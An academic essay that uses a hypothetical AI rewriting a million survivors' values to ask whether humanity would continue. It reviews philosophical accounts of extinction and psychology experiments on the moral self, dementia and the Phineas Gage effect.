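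Scheffler's asteroid could be replaced with an AI that will rewrite everyone's values thirty days after your death. An astronomer compiling a star catalogue could happily keep working if the moral version were coming, since people would still use the catalogue, but a campaigner against torture might give up. The astronomer would have more to fear from the desire version, because people might never open the catalogue. A mother writing letters for her grandchildren would have more to fear from the feeling version. On Scheffler's account, then, it may matter who is asking as well as which values survive.

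Another difficulty is that this way of valuing humanity seems to favour keeping things as they are. Knutzen reads Scheffler as saying that we are attached to a culturally and historically defined form of life, and objects that on this view each generation may as well hope that its culture never changes, though he allows that people with progressive values will want to see those values realised. Mogensen expects people who want to conserve existing things of value to define humanity by mental and physical similarity to the people now alive, and to exclude descendants who have become radically alien. That standard counts against all three versions, but it would also count against an AI that made everyone far kinder than we are.

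R. Jay Wallace, in a response to Scheffler, argues that the humanity we love is a species that has historically sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings. The million have that history and the records of it, but it is less clear whether they still sustain the meanings. In a note on genetic enhancement, Wallace observes that our biological limitations lie behind nearly all meaningful human activities, and that if we changed those limitations too much, the activities might seem to have lost their value. The same worry applies to the feeling version. A poet who cannot grieve could write a flawless elegy, and a runner who feels no pain could finish a marathon, but neither would be doing quite what people used to admire.

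### Successors who lack something

Torres uses the idea of normative extinction to explain what certain futurists fear, and doesn't propose a list of what successors must have. One example is an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips. The AI succeeds us, so this is not final extinction, but these futurists would think a future of paperclips no better than an empty one. Another example is a population that does research, writes poetry and cheers for its favourite teams without any conscious experience.

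The million's children are a harder case, because they would be conscious and could have projects and pleasures of their own. Someone who thinks our successors must care about one another's suffering would say that normative extinction had happened once the children in the moral version had replaced their parents. Someone who thinks our successors must be able to love would say the same of the feeling version. These two people could disagree about which population had suffered normative extinction even if they agreed on every fact about the million. Torres notes that some definitions of humanity require successors to have certain properties. People whose definition includes love or moral concern would call the same events human extinction.

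The table applies these accounts to the three versions. Finneron-Burns gives her own verdict on the original virus, but every entry in the table is an inference from what the philosophers wrote about other cases.

| Account | Moral version | Desire version | Feeling version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finneron-Burns: bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Humanity probably continues | Continues if ability is enough, doubtful if achievement is needed | Doubtful, because flourishing includes relationships |
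| Frick: final value | Loses some or most of its value | Keeps its capacities but may not flourish | Keeps most capacities but may not flourish |
| Ord: humans and any new moral agents | Continues, without the trait he most values | Continues | Continues |
| Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Continues, perhaps with less potential | Continues, probably with less potential | Continues, perhaps with less potential |
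| Scheffler: what we value carries on | Kindness and solidarity go | Many projects and ambitions go | Close friendship and family warmth go |
| Torres: normative extinction, for descendants | Yes, if successors must have moral concern | Yes, if they must have ambitions | Yes, if they must be able to love |

### Losing its value or ceasing to exist

Many of these entries record a loss of value, but something can lose its value without ceasing to exist. Finneron-Burns raises this problem about Frick, who writes that the value of humanity gives us a reason to ensure that it survives in a flourishing state, not merely that it "grimly soldiers on". She finds it unclear whether he thinks humanity would end if flourishing ceased, or would continue without its value. In Hell on Earth, she thinks the answer makes little difference to what he should conclude, because either way he should accept that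 extinction would not be bad.

Her own definition avoids the ambiguity by making what we value part of what humanity is. She argues that a purely biological definition leaves out cases that arguably should count as extinction, or that people would at least find just as troubling. The second claim is weak support for her definition, because a disaster can be as bad as extinction without being extinction, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes such disasters.

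In her favour, some groups do seem to exist only as long as they can do a particular thing. If every member of an orchestra forgot how to play, the orchestra would no longer exist, even if the same people kept meeting. If they gave up symphonies for marches, it would still be the same orchestra, though someone who loved the symphonies might stop coming. The virus is like forgetting how to play, but the moral version seems more like a change of repertoire, since the million can still do most of what humans have always done. Someone like Jonas might reply that humanity's purpose is to respond to moral reasons, and that everything else humans do is as inessential as an orchestra's choice of music.

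Suppose someone finds a cure for the virus after fifty years, and people begin to talk, argue and read again. If humanity ended when the virus struck, the cure has either brought it back or produced a new one. Cherishing humanity would surely give people a reason to hand out the cure. On Frick's account, that is hard to explain if the cure produces a new humanity, because he holds that people can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. It seems more natural to say that humanity was there all along in a terrible condition, and that people had a reason to repair it, as they might repair a damaged painting without wanting a second one. Finneron-Burns could answer that the same humanity returned after a gap, as a chess club can lapse and start again.

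That answer is harder to defend for the million, because they never stopped reasoning, talking or remembering. If an AI restored their moral concern after fifty years, they could read their diaries from those years and be ashamed of what they had done. This suggests that in the moral version humanity continues but has lost much of what made it worth preserving. Concluding that humanity has ended would require the further premise that people who cannot respond to moral reasons are not humanity. Ord comes closest to this premise when he explains why humanity matters, but his definition of humanity still includes every living human.

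## Brain transplants and pills that change one trait

Ord values humanity because human beings can respond to moral reasons. Many people seem to think of individuals similarly, and would more readily doubt that a friend was still the same person if the friend lost their conscience than if they lost their memory. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five experiments to test the essential moral self hypothesis, that people treat moral traits, more than memory or any other mental trait, as what makes someone who they are.

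The hypothesis is about what people believe, so it could be true even if those people are wrong about identity. It also had serious rivals. Since John Locke in the seventeenth century, philosophers have tied personal identity to memories of one's own past. Some psychologists have thought that the traits that matter most are those that distinguish a person from others. Tastes and memories would then matter more than a conscience, since nearly everybody has one. Or people might care only about how large a change is, whatever part of the mind it affects.

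### Jim after the operation

The first experiment used a story about Jim, an accountant in Chicago who suffers a severe head injury in 2049. Surgeons save him by replacing the damaged parts of his brain with tissue from a frozen stock. Each of the 148 American participants read one of five endings. In one, Jim thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the others, he has lost either his ability to recognise objects, his memories from before the accident, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the patient "is still Jim", from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as neutral.

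The average was 2.3 when Jim had not changed, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Losing the ability to recognise objects would make daily life very hard, but the average for that was only 2.7, too close to 2.3 to count as a real difference. This is evidence against the idea that only the size of a change matters. Asked for their reasons, 61 per cent of those who had read about the lost conscience volunteered that morality is what gives a person their identity. Only 34 per cent of those who had read about amnesia said the same of memory, and 23 per cent of those who had read about lost desires said it of desires.

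The experiment supports a ranking of losses much better than it supports the claim that anyone ceases to exist. An average of 4.8 is less than one point past neutral, so the typical participant was far from saying that Jim was gone. Jim scored 2.3 rather than 1 even when his mind was exactly as before, perhaps because some people were uneasy about the operation itself. An average can also hide a split between people who are sure that Jim is gone and people who are sure that he is still there.

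Jim also differs from the million survivors because the experiment only removes part of his mind, while the AI replaces what it removes from theirs. Without a conscience, Jim can no longer judge right from wrong. The people in the moral version still can, but they apply that judgement to the daily timetable. Jim without desires wants nothing, while the people in the desire version want quiet days. If Jim were outraged by late dinners, he might seem more like his old self than if he were outraged by nothing, or he might seem even stranger.

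The lost-conscience story also combines two of the three versions. Jim can't tell right from wrong, and other people's suffering no longer moves him. One participant mentioned both losses when explaining why Jim was no longer himself. Some of the 4.8 may therefore reflect a loss of feeling rather than a loss of moral judgement.

### A pill for each trait

The second experiment separated traits more finely by asking 209 Americans to imagine pills that permanently remove one trait and change nothing else. Participants rated 62 such pills from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). Some pills did harm, such as taking away colour vision, and others did good, such as curing psychopathy. People who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the traits into categories.

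In a further experiment, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body that had none of his original traits. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each trait would move with the soul. In another, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years apart and rated how much each change in him would alter his *true self*, meaning what people take someone to be "deep down" rather than how they happen to act. The table gives the average ratings.

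| Kind of trait | Change to the person after the pill | Moves with the soul (1 to 7) | Change to an old friend's true self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7% | 4.73 | 62.3% |
| Personality | 51.8% | not measured | 45.3% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 4.14 | 31.1% |
| Memories | 39.2% | 4.21 | 36.1% |
| Basic cognition | not measured | not measured | 38.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 2.36 | 29.7% |

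In the remaining experiment, 118 people imagined a reincarnation that preserves someone's true self, and chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived it. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings. Wholesomeness, the least popular moral trait at 58.5 per cent, still did better than creativity, the most popular non-moral trait at 46.6 per cent. People in earlier research had rated creativity and intelligence as more desirable than wholesomeness and compassion, so participants were not simply picking the traits they most admired. Their choices also did not depend on whether they believed in souls or reincarnation.

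The experiment with the old friend is also evidence against the view that distinctiveness is what matters. Participants estimated how common each change is as people age, and the rarer they thought a change was, the less they judged it to alter the friend's true self.

These figures suggest that people would find the moral version the most disruptive of the three, and most changes of desire much less so. People judged that a pill that took away someone's wish to be a doctor changed them by 35.5 per cent, and one that took away their enjoyment of a favourite food by 28.4 per cent. Sexual desires mattered more, and losing the enjoyment of sex was rated at 52.4 per cent. But each pill removed only one desire, whereas the AI has replaced most of them at once, so the Jim who wants nothing is a closer match. Losing all desire weakened people's sense that he was still Jim as much as total amnesia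 did, though the average answer, 3.7, was still slightly on the side of his being Jim.

Emotional capacities fall into more than one category. The sorters counted empathy for the suffering of others as a moral trait, and participants judged that losing it would change a person by 64.3 per cent. The ability to feel pain was counted as a form of perception, but it scored 57.6 per cent, far above the ability to see colour at 40.6. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that pain scored higher because it is relevant to a being's moral status. Their list of traits includes neither grief nor love, but some results bear on love indirectly. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0 per cent, while losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 18.9. Losing cherished memories of time spent with parents scored 53.4 per cent, and losing memories of commuting scored 21.7. If ties to other people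 account for these gaps, people would probably judge that a man who could no longer love anyone had changed deeply. They may therefore see the feeling version as closer to the moral version than to the desire version, especially if the AI has removed empathy as well as love.

### Which morals, and whose?

Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, replicated the 2014 findings and also compared morality with ideology and religion. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication so far. The comparison is useful because the original study treated religious piety as one of many moral traits, and it scored lowest, at 52.1 per cent. Someone's moral outlook may be tied to a party or a faith, but an AI could change their politics without changing their horror of cruelty.

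Moral beliefs can also be divided by how many people share them. In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) compared moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as whether murder is wrong, with disputed ones, such as whether abortion is wrong. They asked 103 Americans to imagine a pill that changed one thing about a stranger called Chris. On average, participants judged that Chris would change by 43 per cent if the pill changed a widely shared moral belief, 36 per cent if it changed a disputed moral belief or a memory, and 27 per cent if it changed a preference. Their answers were much the same when they imagined taking the pill themselves. In *Who am I?*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues found that children aged eight to ten also thought people would change more if they changed their minds about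 something like hitting than about something like kind lies.

So not all moral changes count equally, and an AI that settled the abortion debate by editing one side would disturb people's sense of identity less than one that made everybody indifferent to beatings. The effect was also weaker in this study than in 2014. The gap between shared moral beliefs and memories was too small to be reliable, though it was reliable in a second study with 266 people. Heiphetz and colleagues think the wording may explain this, because the earlier experiments asked about traits, such as being a criminal, rather than beliefs, such as whether stealing is wrong. It may be easier to imagine someone staying recognisably the same after changing their opinion about theft than after becoming a thief. The million in the moral version have changed in character as well as in opinion, so the earlier figures probably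 apply to them better.

Heiphetz and colleagues also told about half of their participants that the person had chosen to take the pill, and the rest that somebody had forced them to. This made no difference to how much participants thought the person had changed. This suggests that most people would not see the million's lack of consent as a further reason to think that they are no longer themselves.

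### Beyond the United States

All of these participants were American, and Americans may think about the self in unusual ways. For *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues asked 520 people in several countries whether they have a core self that stays exactly the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in such a core averaged 5.45 among Americans and 5.38 among Hindus in India, but 3.11 among lay Tibetans, 2.99 among Bhutanese and 1.71 among monastic Tibetans, whose training teaches that the self is an illusion.

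These differences don't seem to affect the special place of morality. *Identity Is Essentially Moral* describes a study in which Strohminger and her colleagues asked Hindus in India which traits would move with a soul. The participants rated moral traits above other mental traits. Buddhist Tibetans did the same, even though they deny that there is a self to move. People can apparently treat morality as central to who someone is without believing in a permanent self.

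The Tibetans are also a reason not to rely too much on what people say about identity. Every monastic said they would have nothing in common with the person they would be in five years. Yet they feared death more than any other group did, although the researchers had expected them to fear it less because they believe there is no lasting self to lose. Similarly, someone who says that Jim is no longer Jim might still care as much as ever about what happens to him.

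A study in Germany challenges the low ranking of preferences. In *The Aesthetic Self*, Fingerhut, Gomez-Lavin and colleagues (2021) asked 359 adults whether they would see themselves as the same person after one everyday change. People thought switching from classical music to pop would change who they were as much as changing their religion or politics would, and much more than going off spicy food. In a later experiment, people who imagined coming to care about art or music after years of indifference also expected to be greatly changed. A musician in the desire version who no longer wanted to play might therefore have lost more of themselves than the American figures suggest, while a neighbour who had stopped wanting to travel might have lost little.

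But this doesn't show that taste matters as much as morality. The moral changes in the German study were to people's religion and politics, and nobody imagined becoming indifferent to murder. Heiphetz and colleagues found that disputed moral beliefs, as religious and political ones often are, count for less than shared ones.

### Would people act on it?

It is easy to give Jim a 5 on a questionnaire because the answer has no consequences. In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) asked people what they would owe to someone who had changed, partly to answer critics who think that ratings like Jim's measure only similarity. Participants chose a person close to them and imagined that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. In one version both patients behaved normally afterward, in another both had lost their memories, and in a third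 both had lost their consciences. Participants said which patient, if either, was their loved one. They then learned that there was only enough medicine to save one patient.

Among the 290 people in the first study, 18 per cent said that neither patient was their loved one when only the bodies had changed. This rose to 32 per cent after a loss of memory and 40 per cent after a loss of conscience. If both patients had lost their consciences, 23 per cent would save neither, compared with 5 per cent if both had lost their memories. But 67 per cent would save the patient who had their loved one's brain and no conscience, and more people thought that this patient was their loved one than thought that neither was.

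The second study, which was preregistered, asked 288 people whether they would take one of the patients home and care for them until death. This time 26 per cent said that neither patient was their loved one when nothing else had changed, compared with 31 per cent after a loss of memory and 33 per cent after a loss of conscience, but the differences were too small to be reliable. People felt less of a duty to care for someone who had lost their memories or their conscience, and it made no difference which. Everett and colleagues could not explain why the effect had disappeared, since the two studies used almost the same wording. Many experiments have found that morality has a special role in judgments of identity, but the effect may be less dependable when the person has already been through something as strange as a brain swap.

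The patients without a conscience also no longer cared about the people they used to, and felt nothing when the scientist threatened to torture them. They were therefore closer to a combination of the moral and feeling versions than to either one alone. If two thirds of people would still save such a patient, most people would presumably want to rescue the million from harm, whoever they thought the million now were.

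### Looking for someone to trust

Strohminger and Nichols offer two reasons why morality might matter so much. One is that it is central to being human, whereas even a tiny worm has memory. That reason would fit Ord and Frick's views, but Strohminger and Nichols think the other may be more substantial: moral character is a good guide to how someone will behave as a friend, spouse or business partner. We keep track of who people are largely to know whom to deal with, so we pay most attention to the traits that help us decide.

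Strohminger develops this idea by pointing out that few animals recognise one another as individuals, and that the ones that do live in groups and depend on each other. To return favours and punish cheats, an animal has to remember who did what. On her account, when people ask who somebody is deep down, they want to know whether that person will help them or hurt them. This would explain why empathy, which nearly everyone has, matters more to identity than a rare talent, and why Jim's failure to recognise objects hardly counted, since he could still keep a promise.

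Heiphetz and colleagues found some support for a related idea. In a third study, 115 people rated how much changing each of their moral beliefs would affect their relationships with others in their community. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, the gap between shared and disputed beliefs shrank from 17 points to about 8. The importance people gave a belief explained the gap less well. But the same people rated both the effect on relationships and the effect on identity, so the study can't show that worries about relationships cause the judgements about identity.

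If the explanation is right, people can remain who they were without cooperating with one another, because their identity depends on what sort of partner they would make. Suppose the AI feeds the million, settles their disputes and nurses them when they are ill, so that they cooperate only with the AI. A castaway who has nobody to help can still be a generous person. The million whose values the AI has left alone are in a similar position, because they would help each other if the AI ever stopped providing. In the moral version, by contrast, they would let a neighbour starve unless the timetable required them to help.

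People in the desire version would still be honest and loyal, so they would make good partners for anyone who could interest them in a project. People in the feeling version could keep promises on principle, but nobody would choose them as a spouse or close friend. If identity is about finding partners, the AI has changed people in the desire version the least, from other people's point of view.

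The moral survivors might disagree with this. If the AI punished a whole dormitory whenever one person was late, its members would have good reason to watch for punctuality as we watch for honesty. If a friend began missing meals, they might say he was no longer the man they knew. A visitor from before the rewriting, looking for someone to help her escape, would say the same about all of them. The survivors and the visitor would be using "the same person" for the same purpose, but they would reach opposite verdicts because they needed different things from the people around them.

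Some evidence suggests that people's own values influence such verdicts. Strohminger notes that people who score high in psychopathy give less weight to morality when they judge whether someone else is the same person. She says this is the only time she has failed to find the usual effect, and she thinks it supports the idea that people judge others' identity by what they themselves value. Peer Community In, a platform for reviewing research, describes a replication in which participants thought a change reflected someone's true self more when it agreed with their own politics. If an AI made a million people indifferent to cruelty and then asked them whether they were still themselves, many would probably say yes.

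It also matters that the million change together. After taking the pill, Chris falls out with neighbours who still think murder is wrong. In the moral version, everyone's neighbours have changed in the same way, so their friendships might suffer much less. If expectations about relationships drive these judgements, the survivors would have little reason to see one another as strangers. None of these experiments involved a whole community changing at once.

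The closest evidence about groups comes from research on companies. Strohminger reports that people treat integrity as more central to a company's identity than its profits or the quality of its products. If they think of humanity in the same way, they might say that a humanity indifferent to beatings was no longer the humanity they knew, even if it still made music and discoveries. But a company that turns dishonest still owes its old debts, so its creditors have good reason to treat it as the same company.

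## Families of people with dementia

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked 248 relatives and friends of real patients questions similar to those that readers had answered about the imaginary Jim. About three quarters were the patient's spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

### Three diseases

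Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia can make people dishonest, tactless and indifferent to others, though their memory stays fairly good. *Do You Remember Who You Are?* (Gligorov and Langston, 2021) describes patients who lose affection for their families, change their politics or religion, and take up odd new enthusiasms, such as vacuuming the house over and over. Alzheimer's disease first makes it hard to form new memories, and in time patients struggle to recall the central events and relationships of their lives. Their personalities usually change less than those of people with frontotemporal dementia. ALS mainly destroys control of the muscles.

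ALS served as the control. Any grave illness can make someone seem changed, by ending careers and making spouses into caregivers. ALS does this too but mostly spares the mind, so comparing it with dementia helps to isolate the effect of mental damage. Relatives in all three groups reported about the same impairment in daily life, so the differences between the groups probably don't come from one disease being more disabling than another.

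| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| I still know who the patient is (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Changes are deep, not superficial (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Daily life impaired (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

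The diseases ranked in the same order on every question about identity. But the average answer for frontotemporal dementia was 2.99, about halfway between "not at all" and "completely" the same person underneath, and few of these patients can have seemed like strangers all the time.

### Morality, memory and language

Comparing diseases is a crude test, because some people with Alzheimer's become unkind and some with frontotemporal dementia forget things. Strohminger and Nichols therefore also looked at changes in individual patients. Relatives rated how much each of 64 traits had changed since the illness began. They also rated memory loss, language problems, depression and difficulty with movement. From the 64 traits, Strohminger and Nichols analysed the fifteen most closely tied to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the fifteen least closely tied to it, such as curiosity,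 humour and energy.

A statistical model then estimated how much each kind of change adds to the impression that someone is no longer the same person. For example, it estimates how differently the relatives of two patients would answer the identity questions if the patients were equally forgetful, depressed and short of words but their moral traits had changed to different degrees. A weight near 0 means that a symptom adds almost no information once the others are known. If the weight is near 1, the symptom and the impression rise almost together.

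Moral change had a weight of 0.73 and language loss a weight of 0.15. Memory loss and changes in the non-moral traits had weights close to zero and no detectable effect. All the predictors together accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in how far patients seemed to have lost their identity.

Moral change was also the only reliable predictor within each form of dementia. Its weight was 0.80 in frontotemporal dementia and 0.52 in Alzheimer's, where moral decline is not the main symptom. However, memory loss had a weight of 0.28 among the Alzheimer's patients. That could easily be chance in a group of 114, but a larger study might find that memory matters somewhat.

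Even so, someone can forget a great deal and remain familiar. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard told The New Republic about a man whose wife had Alzheimer's (*Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*). She couldn't remember him, but he was sure that she knew who he was because she asked him to stay every night when he put her to bed.

In the frontotemporal group, "moral change" covered antisocial behaviour, apathy, and loss of inhibition and empathy, so it included changes in feeling as well as in moral judgement. Genevieve Wanucha, a science writer whose mother died of frontotemporal dementia, told The New Republic that patients in the early stages can usually say that stealing a wallet is wrong, but do such things anyway because they no longer care. Doctors had told her about patients without empathy, such as a husband who shrugs and goes to watch television when his wife cuts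 her finger.

These patients resemble the people in the feeling version at least as much as they resemble those in the moral version. But among the Alzheimer's patients, blunted emotion had almost no weight of its own. Relatives of someone in the feeling version might therefore mind the loss of sympathy much more than the general calm. The desire version might trouble them less, since reduced motivation had almost no weight in frontotemporal dementia. However, the study didn't cover people who had acquired a whole new set of desires.

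### Damaged relationships

Relatives also reported how much their relationship with the patient had deteriorated. Moral change was again the strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.59, and language loss was the only other reliable one. When Strohminger and Nichols added the relatives' answers about the patient's identity to this model, the weight of moral change fell to 0.06. They concluded that moral decline harms a relationship because it makes the patient seem like a different person.

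The influence could also run the other way. A wife whose husband has hurt her for years may come to feel that he is not the man she married. Strohminger and Nichols tested a model with this order and found weaker links, so they preferred the original model. But the same people answered all the questions in a single survey, so comparing models can't show which change came first. Anger alone might lead someone to give the patient low marks for honesty, identity and the relationship. Heiphetz and colleagues had the same problem when they linked identity to expected relationships in their study of imagined pills.

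The volunteers came from online support groups, and about a fifth of those who began the survey did not finish it. People whose relationships have suffered badly may be more likely to join these groups, while people who have walked away from a patient may not join. Most of the respondents were American women, and most of the patients were men.

Strohminger and Nichols asked relatives instead of the patients, with good reason. People with dementia are often unaware of their condition, and they may have lost the memories they would need to compare themselves with who they used to be. The million survivors would still have their memories, but they would judge the change by their new values.

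The AI replaced people's old values with new ones, whereas these diseases mostly take things away, as Jim's injury did. Strohminger has described one exception, her grandmother, who was "not a very nice person" before dementia made her kind. Although the change was an improvement, her grandmother "didn't seem like the same person" to her. One anecdote is weak evidence, but it suggests that relatives may react to the size of a change as well as its direction.

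### Does someone who turns cruel cease to exist?

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that researchers have misinterpreted answers like these, because many experiments confuse how similar someone is to their former self with whether they are the same individual. If Jim loses his conscience, he may seem like a different person, but people would still expect him to repay his debts and wouldn't think he needed a new passport.

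De Freitas and colleagues reply with a story that Starmans and Bloom had told about Bob, who is generous and kind to animals at twenty but later robs stores and kicks dogs. They reverse the story, so that a cruel Bob becomes kind. Both changes are equally large, so if people judged only similarity, they should be equally ready to say that Bob is gone. But people consistently say that Bob is gone when he loses his goodness and that he is still Bob when he improves, apparently because they think the improvement brought out goodness that was there all along.

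De Freitas and colleagues also appeal to the families of dementia patients. To these relatives, the body seems like a shell that the person they loved no longer inhabits, and the researchers think they mean more than that the person has changed a great deal. On this view, passports and taxes are matters of legal identity, which depends on superficial facts such as having the same body and date of birth.

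Starmans and Bloom reply in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* (2018). They accept that people see turning bad as a greater change than turning good, and they accept the explanation for this. But they argue that kindness can be the most important thing about Bob without his existence depending on it. They compare the remark that Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" to saying "I'm just not myself today". They also doubt that legal identity is so separate from our ordinary sense of who is who. If surgeons put Fred's brain into the body of the dead Bob, we would give the patient a new legal identity, but we never do this for someone who has merely become immoral.

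Starmans and Bloom have the better argument about existence. The story of the two Bobs shows that people consider more than likeness, but it doesn't show that they think anyone has died. The dementia study can't settle the question either, because a relative who calls a patient a stranger may mean only that the patient has changed greatly, and the researchers didn't ask whether the patient had ceased to exist.

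Starmans and Bloom concede that severe dementia might end a person while the body lives on. This has little bearing on the million survivors, who have kept their memories and can reason as well as ever.

Even if the families were talking only about similarity, their reports would still matter to some philosophers. Gligorov and Langston think that the continuity of a self requires enough similarity between one stage of life and the next, rather than strict identity. A self can then continue from 25 to 95 despite great change, as long as the stages in between are linked. On this view, rewriting someone's values overnight might break a continuity that a slow rewrite would preserve, even if both left the person equally indifferent to beatings. But frontotemporal dementia is also slow, and many relatives still feel that they have lost someone.

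### Phineas, but not truly Phineas

Knobe offers a way to take the families seriously without supposing that anyone has died. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, he considers a physics professor who runs experiments and publishes papers but clings to her theory whatever the evidence. People agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but that she isn't one if you think about what it really means to be a scientist. They apply two standards, one based on fairly superficial features and the other on the values that science is supposed to embody.

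Knobe thinks that names work the same way. He gave 205 people one of two stories about Phineas by the philosopher Kevin Tobia. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that the man after the accident is in one sense clearly still Phineas but ultimately not truly Phineas at all. Agreement averaged 5.5 when Phineas had turned cruel and 4.6 when he had turned kind. Tobia's study had not offered this double answer, and its participants were on average undecided about the cruel Phineas. Most people seem to have wanted to say both that he was still Phineas and that he was not.

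This account also explains why the direction of a change matters. A thing can fall short of its own values, as present-day science does, and it can change in ways that bring it closer to them. Nearly everyone thinks that a kind Phineas who turns cruel has stopped living up to his values. People's answers vary widely when a cruel Phineas turns kind, because some think his values really were cruel and others think he was decent deep down.

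Knobe and several colleagues found the same difference between losing good and bad qualities when they asked about things other than people, including a physics paper, a rock band, a university and a nation. People might therefore be more likely to say that humanity was no longer truly humanity if it lost its compassion than if it lost its cruelty. They would still have to agree on what humanity is about. Someone who thinks it is about discovery could feel that the moral version stays true to humanity and the desire version betrays it.

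Knobe notes that "not truly" is a criticism only when the thing really is what it fails to live up to. Saying that Bach's partitas fail to embody punk rock is no insult, because they are not punk rock. He also gives the example of a racist who says that someone isn't "really human", which degrades her precisely because she is human. Saying that the million are no longer truly human, in Knobe's sense, presupposes that they are human, so it can't be a reason to treat them as anything less.

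### Counting people and collecting debts

Several later experiments have tried to separate the two senses. Schwenkler and colleagues reran the story of Jim's brain surgery and analysed the answers of 171 people. Participants rated whether the patient "is still Jim" on a scale where 7 meant strong disagreement. The average was 1.93 when his mind was unchanged, 2.73 when he had no memories and 3.22 when he had no conscience, though the gap between the last two was too small to be reliable. The researchers also asked again how many people the story described, and 86 per cent answered "one" when Jim's mind was unchanged, 91 per cent when he had no memories and 93 per cent when he had no conscience.

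Lithuanian makes the distinction easier to draw because it has one phrase for being the same individual, *tas pats*, and another for being the same in character, *toks pats*. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lithuanian speakers were more willing to call someone the same person after memory loss once the researchers had made clear which sense they meant. INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika* reports that Strohminger and Nichols themselves later worked with Dranseika, a philosopher, to design a new test around these Lithuanian phrases because English has no clear way to mark the difference.

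Debts offer another test, since normally only the borrower has to repay a loan. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) told 289 Americans about someone who borrows $10,000, gets a speeding ticket on the way home, and later needs the same kind of brain surgery as Jim. She wakes up having lost either her conscience or her ability to swim. Participants thought losing her conscience changed her much more. Yet 87 per cent of all participants said she still had to repay the loan and 92 per cent said she had to pay the ticket, and it made no difference which she had lost.

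This could be because people thought she was still the borrower, or because they thought she was a new person but the debt stayed with her body. Protzko and colleagues tested this with a story in which surgeons swap the brains of two women, one of whom owes $2,000. Of the 257 participants who thought somebody should pay, half took all the money from the account of the borrower's original body, 21 per cent took it all from the account of the borrower's mind, and the rest divided it. If so many people charge the body even when the mind has moved elsewhere, debts are a poor guide to whom they regard as the same person. The counting experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's views about money.

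Medical instructions raise a similar question that matters more for the million. Knobe describes a study about Robin, who signs a document refusing resuscitation if she reaches a certain condition. Dementia then changes her greatly, and she later reaches that condition. Participants were no less willing to have doctors follow the document when she had lost her good traits than when she had lost her bad ones. Turning bad may make people say that someone is "not truly" who she was, but it doesn't seem to make them less willing to follow her earlier request. A rescuer who restored the million's old values because they had once asked for this might therefore find some public support, though refusing treatment is a much smaller decision than consenting to have one's mind altered again.

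### Visiting a brother

Suppose the AI lets a woman from the million it left unaltered visit her brother, who is one of the million in the moral version. He recognises her at once and remembers their childhood holidays. When she tells him that she saw a man being beaten on the way, he asks whether the beating made anyone late for supper.

She could say, as relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia did, that he seems like a stranger and that she isn't sure he is the same person underneath. She might also save half her bread for him and refuse to escape without him. These reactions don't conflict, because she would be caring for the individual she grew up with while mourning the character he used to have.

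People could take the same view of the whole million. The million could still be our people even if they no longer carry on what we were, because they have abandoned something we think humanity is about. Being our people may be enough to give others a duty to help them, so someone who holds this view need not decide whether humanity has ended before attempting a rescue.

Dementia is a less helpful comparison if the AI changes everyone. A patient who feels no concern for others can still live safely because someone else does. Wanucha told The New Republic that families have to keep bank cards and car keys out of reach, and that answering such a person with patience every day is "a real choice". If an AI removed everyone's concern for others, a wife would be as indifferent as her husband, and any care they received would have to come from the AI or from habits that survived the rewriting. Only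 people speaking before the change could then say "they are still our people", and they would be in the position of a family that has just heard the diagnosis.

The comparison with dementia fails completely for the children of the million survivors. A relative who says that a patient is no longer himself is comparing him with the man he was. A child who grows up in the moral version has never minded a beating, so her indifference may fit the only character she has ever had. If it breaks with anything, it must be with the values of the people who came before her.

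## A country that changes what it teaches

A group can outlive all its members, and its values can also change. Psychologists have asked people whether a country, a university or a band is still the same one after its values change. The answers follow a pattern researchers first noticed in judgements about individuals.

### The Phineas Gage effect

Philosophers have often cited the real Phineas Gage, who had his accident in 1848, to support the view that a large enough change in character seems to end one person and leave another in their place. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested this by keeping the size of the change constant and reversing its direction. On a scale that Schwenkler and colleagues later reused, where higher numbers mean that the original man is gone, 140 people gave an average of 3.26 when Phineas turned cruel and 2.61 when he turned kind.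 The Phineas Gage effect is people's greater tendency to see a break in identity when someone changes for the worse.

Tobia finds the same pattern in fiction. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie Gordon, a man with a mental disability, becomes highly intelligent through surgery, but the improvement doesn't last. Commentators have described his gain in intelligence as bringing out the real Charlie and its loss as a kind of death, even though he ends up much as he began.

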